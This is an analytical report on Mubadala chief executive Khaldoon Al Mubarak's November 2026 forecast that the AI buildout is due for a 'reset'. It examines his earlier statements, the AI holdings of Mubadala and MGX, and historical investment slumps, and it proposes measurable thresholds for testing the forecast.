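# The Mubadala chief executive's forecast of an AI reset, November 2026

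## What Al Mubarak said on 16 November 2026

Khaldoon Al Mubarak is the chief executive of Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven United Arab Emirates. On 16 November 2026, at a conference in Silicon Valley, he said that the AI buildout and the wider economy were due for a "reset". (The AI buildout is the construction and equipping of data centres for artificial intelligence, and the spending on it.) He thought the downturn did not have to be harsh. He also said that computing power was harder to get than energy or capital.

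Al Mubarak is more closely involved in the AI buildout than most people who make forecasts about it. He has run Mubadala, which manages about $385 billion, since it began in 2002. The Milken Institute's biographical note, *His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, also lists him as vice chairman of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm, and as a board member of the technology group G42 and the state oil company ADNOC. He probably hears about orders and delays before outsiders do, but he also has an interest in what outsiders believe about them.

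### The terms

Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Energy exporters such as the UAE and Norway use these funds to invest oil and gas income in other assets. In *His Excellency Khaldoon Al Mubarak*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, Al Mubarak told the host, Microsoft president Brad Smith, that his performance is measured over three, five or ten years and that he feels no quarterly pressure. This matters for the forecast because a fund that can wait several years may find a downturn tolerable when a company with loans to repay does not.

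Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and Nvidia is the leading supplier. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argued in April 2026 that AI companies were running out of compute. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) describes some signs of the shortage: OpenAI had cut back its video generator Sora to free chips for its main services, customers of Anthropic's coding tool were hitting their usage limits sooner than they expected, and the cost of time on Nvidia chips had risen by about 48% in a few months.

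In a May 2026 panel discussion, Robin Vince of the bank BNY listed power, real estate and cooling alongside chips as parts of the buildout (Milken Institute, *Global Capital Markets*, 2026, transcript). Jon Gray of the investment firm Blackstone said on the same panel that a handful of companies had just announced a combined $750 billion of spending. Larry Fink, who heads the asset manager BlackRock, put the cost of a data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at $50 billion to $75 billion (NDTV Profit, *BlackRock CEO Larry Fink Says Compute Could Become New Asset Class*).

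Much of that money comes from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that also make large profits from other businesses. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that Nvidia receives about 40% of the major cloud providers' capital spending and about 80% of other AI infrastructure operators' spending (The National, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, 2026). If neoclouds resemble that second group, they have much less to rely on besides chips.

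Nvidia also invests in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products, so sales can look healthier than independent demand would make them. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, rejected the charge in an interview with Fortune (2025). He said the companies were working together because supply and demand had shifted so violently, and that the main constraint was the physical bottleneck in getting the best compute to the leading AI developers, not funding. Al Mubarak ranked the constraints similarly eleven months later.

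An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Researchers use the term for slumps in the 1970s and the late 1980s, when governments and companies cut support after the technology disappointed them. Investors call a fall of at least 10% from a recent high in a share index a correction, and a fall of at least 20% a bear market. A correction can happen without any data centre being late, and a winter in research funding would be a far bigger event than a correction or a late data centre.

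### The interview

Al Mubarak spoke at Silicon Valley & The World, a conference run by the news organisation Semafor. Semafor (2026) had announced it as two days of live journalism that would bring technology founders together with officials and financiers. Semafor's event page, *Silicon Valley & The World* (2026), lists Al Mubarak and Intrator as speakers and advisory board members, and Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the co-chairs. It gives the dates as 17 and 18 November, so the interview seems to have taken place the day before the main programme. Mubadala sponsors Semafor, but Semafor said that Mubadala did not sponsor this interview.

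This account is second-hand. It relies on Stanciuc (2026), *Mubadala CEO tells Semafor the AI boom is due for a reset*, which summarised Semafor's report for the technology site The Next Web the next morning. The article has two passages of direct speech and paraphrases the rest, including most of the claims.

"Reset" is one of the words Al Mubarak may not have used. Stanciuc writes, without quotation marks, that the buildout and the wider economy are due for "a reset of sorts". Her link to Semafor's report puts "due for a reset" before "Mubadala CEO says", where headlines usually place a quotation. So those four words are probably Al Mubarak's, and "of sorts" is probably a journalist's addition, but the exact phrase is too uncertain to rely on. According to Stanciuc, he called the buildout part of a cycle and said that the global economy had enjoyed a strong run.

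Asked whether an AI winter was coming, Al Mubarak said that it was. He then softened the answer in words that Stanciuc quotes: "Winter doesn’t mean minus 30 degrees. It could be a nice pleasant winter." This is less of a forecast than it sounds, because "could" also allows for a harsh winter. A pleasant one would hardly count as an AI winter, which usually means a sharp loss of money and interest. He seems to have accepted the questioner's term but used it in a weaker sense to fit a milder view.

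Al Mubarak's views on the inputs to the buildout are available only in paraphrase. He was not worried about energy, found access to capital acceptable, and considered getting enough compute the biggest challenge. "Acceptable" is a lukewarm word, but it is unclear from the paraphrase whether he used it.

Al Mubarak said of the rivalry between the United States and China that one has to go with one country or the other, and that Abu Dhabi was "betting on the US technology stack". The stack is American chips, cloud services and AI models used together. He added that he hoped any US government, Republican or Democratic, would be open to partnership.

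Stanciuc's account gives no date or size for the reset, and no measure by which anyone could recognise it. Both a 10% dip in chip shares next spring and a halving of data-centre construction in 2029 would fit Al Mubarak's words. Some share prices were already falling when he spoke, so a listener could not tell whether the reset lay ahead or had started. The word "due" suggests it would come soon, but anyone who believes in cycles already expects a downturn eventually, and without a date the forecast adds little to that belief.

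Expecting a downturn while staying keen on AI assets was a common position among insiders that month. The week before Al Mubarak spoke, the technology newsletter Newcomer polled the audience at its Cerebral Valley AI Summit, and 80% of those who answered thought the AI industry was in a bubble, likely to deflate in 2027 or later. The same audience was almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's coming share sale.

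Investment booms often end in a glut, when builders add too much capacity, prices fall and the weakest borrowers fail. Al Mubarak described a shortage, however, and it is unclear why the buildout would slow down while its main product is scarce. Galabov's talk in April suggests one answer. He separated the demand for chips from the behaviour of the stock market, and on that view share prices can drop while every chip stays in use. Scarcity itself could also slow the buildout, because operators cannot fill the halls they have planned. Or a general recession could come first and reduce AI spending. These would be quite different events, and Stanciuc's account does not show which of them Al Mubarak had in mind.

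### What he had said before

Al Mubarak had been publicly enthusiastic about AI for years. In April 2025, at an earlier Semafor event in Washington, he called himself a "huge believer" and predicted that the technology would transform the world, according to Semafor's *Mubadala CEO* (2025). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether the talk of hype had made him choosier. He said no, and that Mubadala had "a lot of conviction" in the field. The next day, however, he told a panel that the fund used to take a ten-year view but that with AI "even five years is hard", according to the broadcaster CNA.

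The podcast with Smith, which they recorded at the same Davos meeting, is the most useful comparison because Smith asked him directly about a bubble. Al Mubarak did not accept the bubble argument. He said an oversupply could come at some point but thought the world was "nowhere near that", and he expected demand to stay ahead of supply until 2030 or even 2035. He said data centres, chips and energy were all in short supply and worth investing in. He was bullish about the hyperscalers but would "stay on the fence" about the valuations of the companies that make AI models.

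Ten months later he told an audience that a winter was coming. Whether this was a reversal depends on what he meant by a reset. In January he denied that there was a glut, and in November he still saw a shortage of compute. If he meant a fall in the valuations of model companies, the two statements are consistent, because in January he had left that question open. If he meant a fall in the construction of data centres, he had changed his mind a good deal, because in January he expected supply to be catching up for years. Stanciuc's paraphrase applies the reset to the buildout itself, which suggests the second reading.

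Al Mubarak's stated position changed most clearly on energy. Stanciuc presents his ranking as a view he already held and cites the podcast for it. The podcast supports her on compute but contradicts her on energy, because he listed energy among the things in short supply and said the shortage would last for the foreseeable future. Fink also said in May that power was in short supply, along with compute and chips.

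Al Mubarak may have changed his view between January and November, but it seems at least as likely that he was speaking from Abu Dhabi's position. The Circuit's *Mubadala’s Al Mubarak* (2024) reports that at Davos in January 2024 he described the power needs of AI data centres as an "unbelievable demand story" and an opportunity for investors. Two years later, on the panel that Digital Watch's *Where Can New Growth Come From?* (2026) transcribes, he said that the UAE produces energy of every kind at a viable cost and can turn it into "that token of intelligence", the next barrel of oil. (Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process.) A country with cheap energy to sell can profit from a global shortage and need not worry about it. But Stanciuc reports the November remark as part of an answer about the global buildout, where it is a much stronger claim.

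His complaint about compute also reflects local conditions. In December 2025, on stage in Abu Dhabi for the Milken Institute's *Michael Milken in Conversation with His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak* (2025), he said the UAE had a couple of thousand of the relevant chips in operation and the whole region no more than 10,000. The US Department of Commerce had just approved the export of about 35,000 more for Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project in the emirate. By comparison, Broadband Breakfast reports that Elon Musk's company xAI was expanding from about 200,000 chips to 555,000 by April 2026, although counts that mix different generations of chip are only roughly comparable. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala says needs more compute to power AI push* (2025), also from December, illustrated how urgently the fund wanted computing power for its own work with the quotation "We needed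 it yesterday." Someone in this position would rank compute first even if the rest of the world had plenty, but Galabov and Fink, who were not in this position, also saw a shortage.

The line about choosing between the US and China sounds sharper than his answer in January, when the Bloomberg interviewer asked whether dealing with competing blocs worried him and he said, "We try to be agnostic." Mubadala also kept investing in China, which Rahman (2026), in *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus*, listed in October among the countries where the fund planned to invest more. The two positions are compatible if the November remark applies only to AI technology, where Abu Dhabi needs Washington's approval for the American chips it wants, and not to the rest of the portfolio.

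### The claims that can be tested

The pleasant winter has to be set aside, since "could" rules nothing out. What remains is a set of claims of uneven quality, and for each of them some observation would count against it:

- The AI buildout is due for a reset. This can fail only after someone supplies a deadline, a size and a measure.
- The wider economy is due for one as well. It needs a separate test, because AI spending could fall during an expansion or hold up through a recession.
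- Energy is not a worry. Finished data centres that stand idle for lack of power would count against it, and the answer may differ between the Gulf and the United States.
- Access to capital is acceptable. Sound projects that cannot borrow, or can borrow only at punishing rates, would count against it. Neoclouds would probably feel this before hyperscalers do.
- Compute is the hardest input to get. Falling rental prices for chips would count against it, as would chips that sit in storage while they wait for electricity. This is harder to check than it looks, because Broadband Breakfast lists power and grid connections among the causes of the compute shortage.
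- Abu Dhabi is betting on the US technology stack. A large purchase of Chinese AI chips would contradict this, whereas a Mubadala investment in some other Chinese industry would not.

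## What Mubadala owns in AI and whether it acts on the forecast

Mubadala is probably large enough to get through a sharp fall in AI asset prices. Its portfolio grew 17% in 2025 to $385 billion, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets returns and deployments in 2025*. Returns averaged 10.7% a year over five years and 10.3% over ten. Mubadala has published no annual revenue or net income since 2021, and the multi-year averages it reports instead smooth out a single bad year.

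About 44% of the assets are in North America, according to Stanciuc, who cites Semafor, and Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala’s assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026). Another 24% are in the UAE, 15% in Europe and 13% in the Asia-Pacific region. Private equity, which mostly means stakes in companies without a stock-market listing, makes up 42% of the portfolio, and publicly traded assets make up 20%. AI investments could fall into any of these categories, so the breakdown does not show how much Mubadala has invested in AI. It suggests that the fund could not sell its AI holdings quickly, since private stakes can take months to sell. Private stakes also have no daily price, so a fall in AI values would appear late in Mubadala's accounts.

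### The holdings

Mubadala's best-known AI investments go through MGX, which it founded with G42 in 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when the launch of ChatGPT persuaded Abu Dhabi that it needed a dedicated AI investor. Mubadala keeps some distance from MGX's decisions, at least in public. In December 2025, a moderator asked Waleed Al Muhairi, Mubadala's deputy chief executive, whether OpenAI was still a good bet. He replied that MGX had made that investment and would have to answer, according to the transcript of the Milken Institute's *Navigating the Crosscurrents*. But Al Mubarak is MGX's vice chairman, so he almost certainly knows what it buys.

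By layer, the main holdings are these:

- Chips: Mubadala's oldest large investment here is GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer that Abu Dhabi set up in 2009 with factories from the chip designer AMD. It does not make the most advanced processors, so the AI boom helps it less than it helps Nvidia. MGX's first fund also covers semiconductors, according to Quartz (2026).
- Data centres and rented compute: In October 2025 MGX joined BlackRock's infrastructure arm and others in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) recounts. The buyers have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expansion, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX is also planning up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France with the state investment bank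 Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral. Mubadala itself put $100 million into Together AI, an American company that rents out compute for open-source models, in a funding round announced in July 2026.
- Model developers: MGX holds stakes in three direct competitors. It co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February 2026 and joined a $65 billion round in May. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, and in January it joined a $20 billion round for xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX. These dates and sums come from The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026).
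- Applications: MGX joined a $5 billion round for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI tools on their own data, at a valuation of $190 billion. It has twice backed Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, as Gulf News reports.

Most of these sums are totals for a whole deal or funding round, and MGX's own share is much smaller. MGX's chief investment officer, Ali Osman, said in April 2025 that it would invest $8 billion to $10 billion a year, in amounts of $1 billion to $2 billion each (Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX sees US on the ‘bleeding edge’ for AI technology* (2025)). Not all of MGX's money belongs to Mubadala, either. An MGX spokesperson put MGX's paper gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion after Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, but Mubadala shares that gain with G42 and possibly with outside investors.

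Mubadala also has a stake in Anthropic through the Abu Dhabi Investment Council. The National names the council among Anthropic's major backers, and Aletihad (2026) describes it as Mubadala's indirect investment arm, which placed $19 billion with outside fund managers in 2025.

Mubadala may have a third holding, in Anthropic. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its Anthropic shares in March 2024, the largest buyer was a Mubadala subsidiary, ATIC Third International Investment Company. It agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, about $30 each, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). It is unclear whether ATIC still holds them. Anthropic's prospectus lists only Amazon and Alphabet as large shareholders and does not identify the investors who sold shares in the offering, according to Asianet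 Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

The prospectus figures imply that Anthropic now has about 18 billion shares. It seems to have had only some hundreds of millions in 2024, so it has probably split its shares, and ATIC's holding would now be well over 100 million shares. The selling shareholders offered 23.6 million in total, so if ATIC has sold its whole stake, it must have sold most of it earlier, in private.

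Unless MGX's investment in Anthropic's February 2026 round grew a lot before signing, most of its $20 billion gain must have come from shares it already held. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that month that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in that round to roughly $1.7 trillion at the first day's close, so such an investment would have gained perhaps $3 billion. Money invested in the May round, at $965 billion, would have gained less per dollar. ATIC could have passed its shares to MGX, but an ordinary MGX investment of about $2 billion at Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion would explain most of the gain just as well, so I would call the question open.

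### What a fall would cost

How much a reset would hurt a fund depends on what else falls along with its AI holdings. If a hypothetical fund had 15% of its money in AI assets and those assets fell by 40%, it would lose 0.15 × 0.40, or 6% of its total value. For a fund of Mubadala's size, that is about $23 billion. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for Mubadala.

This assumes that everything else keeps its price, which is unlikely. Other technology shares have risen on the same hopes. Power plants, land and loans may depend on the same data centres. And Al Mubarak expected a reset in the wider economy too, which would pull down holdings that have nothing to do with AI. The total loss is the sum of each holding's share multiplied by its fall:

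| Holding (illustrative) | Share of fund | Fall | Loss to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assets | 15% | 40% | 6.00% |
| Other technology companies | 20% | 20% | 4.00% |
| Power, property and loans tied to data centres | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Everything else | 55% | 5% | 2.75% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.75% |

The loss more than doubles, to about $53 billion on $385 billion, even though nothing outside AI falls by more than a fifth. At its average return over the past five years, Mubadala would need about seven months to earn back the 6% loss and about a year and a half to earn back the 13.75% loss. These estimates are optimistic because the past five years include the boom. Still, an investor that reports returns over five and ten years could reasonably call either outcome a pleasant winter.

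In a downturn, cash would be a more immediate problem for Mubadala than valuations. In 2025 it invested $39 billion and received $38 billion in proceeds, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. If the market for new listings and company sales closed, proceeds would shrink even if none of the holdings failed. The fund would then have to invest less, borrow, or ask its owner for money. Carlos Obeid, its chief financial officer, said that its liquidity rests on "consistent access to diversified sources of capital". A severe downturn could cut off some of that access when the fund needed it.

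### What the fund gains from each claim

An owner of AI assets gains little by predicting that they will fall, which is a modest reason to take the forecast seriously. But Mubadala invests tens of billions of dollars a year and would like to pay less for what it buys. The chief executive's warning is also undated, so he can point to it after a crash, and nobody can hold it against him if prices rise.

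He has the strongest interest in predicting that the reset will be mild. If other investors expect a short dip, they will hold on to their assets, which supports the price of Mubadala's. MGX also has outside investors to reassure. It closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it* calls this a change for Abu Dhabi, which used to invest its own oil wealth abroad and is now raising other people's money. A firm raising outside money would not want its vice chairman to forecast a severe downturn.

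The remark that access to capital is acceptable suggests the same thing. The AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX formed with BlackRock and Microsoft, planned to raise $30 billion from investors and reach $100 billion with debt, according to Semafor. Lenders would have to supply most of the money, and they will charge more if they think capital is getting scarce.

Mubadala has conflicting interests on compute. Scarcity helps Aligned, Together AI and SpaceX, which leases out computing capacity, but hurts OpenAI and Anthropic, which was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by the middle of 2026 (Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026)). Mubadala is also a buyer. According to Semafor, it uses AI to screen deals and monitor assets, and plans to sell technology products of its own. Asked in December 2025 what the American approval of Nvidia chip exports unlocked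 for Mubadala, Al Muhairi said it unlocked nothing because the fund was not a party to it, though he thought the chips would be good for the country.

The national interest is easier to identify, because Al Mubarak's ranking matches what Abu Dhabi has and lacks. A seller of energy might prefer buyers to think that energy is scarce, but a government that wants to host data centres needs them to believe that power will be available. I think the second motive is stronger here, though neither the motives nor the match makes the ranking false.

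The bet on the US technology stack is also what Washington would like to hear, but the fund is backing it with money. The National reports that MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into US projects. A fund with holdings on several continents has no obvious reason to make the wider economy sound weak.

Mubadala's sponsorship of Semafor, including the 2025 event where Osman spoke, is another possible influence. Semafor says Mubadala did not sponsor the November interview, and there is no sign that the relationship shaped his answers. But it could have made the questions gentler. The most useful follow-up would have been to ask when the reset would come or how large it would be.

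### What the fund has done

If Mubadala were acting on a forecast of a near-term fall, it would probably slow its purchases, sell some AI assets or build up cash. It could also look for investments that limit its losses.

Mubadala does not seem to have slowed its investing. It invested a record $39 billion in 2025, and Rahman reported in October 2026 that it meant to keep up that pace. In September it announced a partnership with Together AI to look for AI infrastructure opportunities in the UAE (WAM's *Mubadala, Together AI partner to explore AI infrastructure opportunities in UAE* (2026)). The partnership is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because the announcement commits Mubadala only to exploring and mentions no new investment, and the $100 million it had already invested is less than 0.03% of its portfolio.

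MGX's behaviour is better evidence. In October it was in talks to join OpenAI's next $30 billion round, according to EnterpriseAM's *Alpha Dhabi recycles its SpaceX and Anthropic gains* (2026). The day after Al Mubarak spoke, it disclosed that it had joined a $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, and that same week it bought more Anthropic shares in the public offering. Investors agree deals like these well in advance, so the purchases reflect what MGX believed in October or earlier, and it had little chance to change course after the interview. MGX also serves a national strategy (the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is its chairman) and might keep buying through a downturn it expected.

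Mubadala's proceeds from sales rose by 27% to a record in 2025, as would be expected if it were taking profits before a fall. But the fund reinvested slightly more than it took in, and the published total does not separate AI from other investments.

Mubadala's conduct comes closest to matching the forecast in its approach to cash. At Davos in January 2026, Al Muhairi told The National that it was really important to have enough liquidity to take advantage of pullbacks. In the same interview he said, "I do not think that there is a bubble", provided investors take measured risks, though he expected some of them to lose money. He also said, "We don't try and time the market." A fund with this policy would hold some cash and keep buying whether or not it expected a reset. Mubadala's conduct is therefore as consistent with the opposite forecast as with Al Mubarak's, and is poor evidence of whether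 the fund is acting on his.

Mubadala's use of partners' money is harder to interpret. AsianInvestor's *Mubadala broadens AI funding as valuations test capital capacity* describes the fund using partnerships to expand the capital available for AI at current valuations, while spreading its exposure over data centres, language models and applications. If partners put $6 billion into a $10 billion project that Mubadala would otherwise have funded alone, its possible loss falls to $4 billion. But if it invests the $6 billion it saved in other AI projects on similar terms, it has as much money at risk as before, spread over more projects that may all lose value together. AsianInvestor's word "expand" suggests the second case is closer to the truth.

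Aletihad reports that Mubadala invested in the American insurance broker Trucordia through an instrument that shields it from some losses. No similar protection appears in the public accounts of its AI deals, although investors often keep such terms private.

Mubadala has also been through a technology slump. It was a large investor in SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund, which started in 2017 and lost heavily on the office-rental company WeWork (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). Mubadala's ten-year return of 10.3% covers those years. This experience may be one reason Al Mubarak can talk about winter so calmly, though the Vision Fund's troubles did not come with a long recession or a broad collapse in technology shares.

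### How other state-backed investors prepare

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund sounded more cautious than Mubadala at Davos in January 2026. Its chief executive said the fund would be more selective about AI that year and worried about "short-term heat", while Al Mubarak expressed conviction (Semafor's *AI dominates Gulf deals in Davos* (2026)). The two funds differ less in their holdings than in their tone. Qatar invested in Anthropic in September 2025, when the company was worth $183 billion (Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025)), and was still among its major backers when it listed. The fund also has a stake in xAI. Being selective seems to have meant choosing among AI companies more carefully. Qatar's early entry price protects it more than its caution does, because Anthropic could lose most of its November value before Qatar's first purchase showed a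 loss.

Singapore's GIC owns about 1% of Anthropic, for which it paid more than $4.5 billion. In August 2026 it added to that exposure by forming a partnership with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management to build data centres (The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026)). If Anthropic's growth disappointed, the shares and the data centres could lose value together, which is the risk illustrated by the worked example.

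The listed Abu Dhabi company Alpha Dhabi is reinvesting its gains in the same sector. It has agreed to commit $1 billion to a new fund for AI and other technology companies, and will pay partly with cash from an earlier fund that holds SpaceX and Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM. Turning paper gains into cash is a sensible precaution before a downturn only if the cash doesn't go into similar companies.

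The most explicit preparation comes from Alterra, the UAE's $30 billion climate fund. Two weeks before Al Mubarak's interview, its chief executive, Majid Al Suwaidi, described its investments as a hedge against an AI bubble (Cabral, 2026, *Alterra's investments designed to hedge against AI bubble, says chief executive*). The hedge consists of power assets, which gain from data centres' demand for electricity but would still sell to homes and factories if the AI buildout slowed. How well this works depends on the contracts. A cancelled data centre would barely affect a solar farm that sells to a growing national grid, but a gas plant built beside that data centre to serve it alone would lose its only customer.

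## How to turn "due for a reset" into a claim that can be checked

"Reset" could describe a fall in AI share prices, a halt in data-centre construction, or a collapse in funding for AI research and start-ups. Checking the forecast means treating these as separate claims. For example, Alterra's power plants could lose some customers if data-centre construction halted, but not if only AI share prices fell.

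### Three things that could fall

A reset could mean a fall in the market value of listed companies that depend on AI. It could also mean a fall in capital expenditure, the money that companies put into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, or a fall in funding from governments and investors for AI research and young AI companies. These three can move separately, though people tend to treat them as one because they all fell after 2000.

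Share prices have already fallen without a matching fall in AI spending or funding. In April 2025 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped more than 20% below its December record after President Trump announced new tariffs. It was back at a record by the end of June, and the hyperscalers spent more on data centres that year than in 2024. In February 2026 a sell-off wiped about $1 trillion off American software shares in a week, while AI companies still had ample access to cash, according to Fox Business' *AI leaders argue software will adapt — not die — but valuations are stretched*.

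Spending can also fall while share prices rise. Meta cut its capital expenditure by about 12% in 2023 and its share price nearly tripled, partly because investors had thought it was spending too much. The same could happen across the industry if chips became cheaper or shareholders preferred to receive the cash.

During the AI winter that began in the late 1980s, research funding fell while the American stock market mostly rose. Today, start-ups could run short of money while the hyperscalers kept building for themselves, for example if investors concluded that a few large companies would win.

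### What past slumps looked like

Two official reviews helped cause the AI winter of the 1970s. In 1964 the US government set up ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists, to assess research on machine translation. The committee's sceptical 1966 report led the government to cut its support for that research drastically. The mathematician James Lighthill then assessed AI as a whole for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his very pessimistic report in 1973. The British government ended support for AI research at most universities. Historians usually date the first general winter from about 1974 to 1980.

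The slump of the late 1980s was more commercial. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and found them expensive to maintain and unreliable on unfamiliar cases. Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for the programming language Lisp. Manufacturers had made perhaps 7,000 of these machines by 1988, but the market began to collapse in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. Money for AI stayed scarce into the 1990s.

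Results could disappoint again, and specialised hardware could again lose its value. But in the early 1970s a few public agencies paid for much of the research in AI, so one bad report could do enormous damage. Today companies sell AI products and private investors supply much of the money, so no single report could have that effect. If Nvidia's chips were replaced, the replacement would probably be another AI chip, which would hurt Nvidia and the neoclouds but help everyone who rents compute.

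British railways in the 1840s are a better guide to how a building boom ends. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) gives an index of railway shares that peaked at 1,984 on 8 August 1845. The index had fallen 18% by the end of that November and 66% by its low of 673 on 19 April 1850, almost five years after the peak.

Investment in railway construction kept growing for about two years after share prices began to fall, and peaked at about £44 million in 1847 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). That was 7% to 10% of the UK's annual output, which was then between £460 million and £600 million (Odlyzko, 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*).

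The delay had two causes. Companies usually started work about a year after Parliament approved a line and then needed several years to finish it. Also, by 1850, Odlyzko writes, shareholders had spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them and getting nothing. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new line in 1846, 1,354 in 1847 and 8 in 1850, so approvals fell much earlier than construction did. If AI follows the same pattern, new leases and chip orders will fall well before total spending does.

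The pattern may not carry over, because railway track lasts for decades and AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. That makes a half-finished data centre less worth completing late. Contracts could slow a fall or speed it up. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements describes companies locking in future capacity through long contracts, which would keep construction going, and data-centre leases with exit clauses, which would let hyperscalers stop sooner than the railway companies did.

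The railway evidence also affects how much weight an insider's forecast deserves. Campbell and Turner found that experienced investors supplied much of the capital, and that railway insiders' investments performed worse than those of other experienced groups. If AI is at all similar, Al Mubarak can learn a lot from his position about orders and delays, but less about when the boom will end.

In an earlier British railway boom, in the mid-1830s, share prices collapsed, but companies kept building, and investors eventually earned more than government bonds paid. Odlyzko thinks this may be the only giant investment mania that succeeded. Even a severe fall in share prices therefore would not prove that the builders had been wrong.

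The technology slump of 2000–2002 hit share prices, telecoms investment and start-up funding at the same time. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. New long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States had cost about $100 billion, by Odlyzko's estimate, and much of the fibre lay unused. American telecoms carriers roughly halved their capital expenditure over the next three years. US venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003.

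That boom's financing resembles the current one's, since telecoms equipment makers lent money to their customers. But the telecoms companies had built far more than anyone was using, whereas Al Mubarak described a shortage of compute. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, point to another difference: companies that used information technology did most of the spending in the 1990s, while companies that produce it do most of it now. This probably makes a sudden stop easier, because a handful of boards could decide on it.

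It is harder to say whether the AI boom is large enough to end as badly. Aldasoro and colleagues put spending on American data centres and chip factories at about 1% of US output in mid-2025, half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s and less than a fifth of the size of Japan's property boom or Australia's mining boom. That comparison is already out of date, and size was a poor guide to damage in the past. The dotcom boom was small relative to the economy, but growth slowed more after it than after any other boom they studied.

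### Thresholds, deadlines and data

Al Mubarak supplied none of the thresholds below. They were chosen for this report, and someone with a different idea of a reset could reasonably choose different ones.

| Reading | Measure | Mild | Severe | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Nasdaq Composite, daily close, against its highest close to date | 20% fall | 40% fall | 16 November 2028 |
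| Spending | Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle over four quarters, from company filings, against the highest earlier four-quarter total | 10% fall | 40% fall | Quarters ending by 31 December 2029 |
| Research and start-up funding | Venture capital for AI companies, by calendar year, from PitchBook or Crunchbase, without rounds above $10 billion, against the highest earlier year | 25% fall | 50% fall | Calendar year 2029 |

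In each row, the measure has to cross the line after 16 November 2026. The earlier high can come before that date.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) defines a crash as a fall of 40% within two years, and the severe line for share prices uses that definition. The mild line marks a bear market, which is much easier to reach. The Nasdaq Composite fell that far in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025. At that rate, a prediction of such a fall made at a random time would come true within two years more often than not, so reaching the mild line would be very weak evidence that Al Mubarak had foreseen the fall.

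The mild line for spending would be better evidence, because the big cloud companies' combined capital expenditure was roughly flat in 2023 and a 10% fall would be more than that kind of pause. The severe line is a slightly smaller fall than the one in the telecoms carriers' spending. The deadline is a year later than the one for share prices because railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did. This measure's main weakness is that it leaves out the neoclouds. It also counts dollars rather than computing power, so a steep drop in chip prices could look like a reset while the hyperscalers were installing more compute than ever.

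The measure of start-up funding needs the $10 billion cap because a few companies now dominate the total. According to Fox Business, start-ups worldwide raised more than $340 billion in 2025, and over 65% of it, or at least $221 billion, went to AI companies. The four rounds raised by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the first half of 2026 added up to $237 billion. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market and has little reason to raise venture capital again. Without the cap, its departure alone could lower the total by tens of billions of dollars and look like the start of a winter. The 50% threshold is cautious compared with the dotcom slump, when American venture capital fell by about 60% in the first year. Neither AI winter offers a comparable figure. Public research budgets, which mattered most in the 1970s, would need a separate check.

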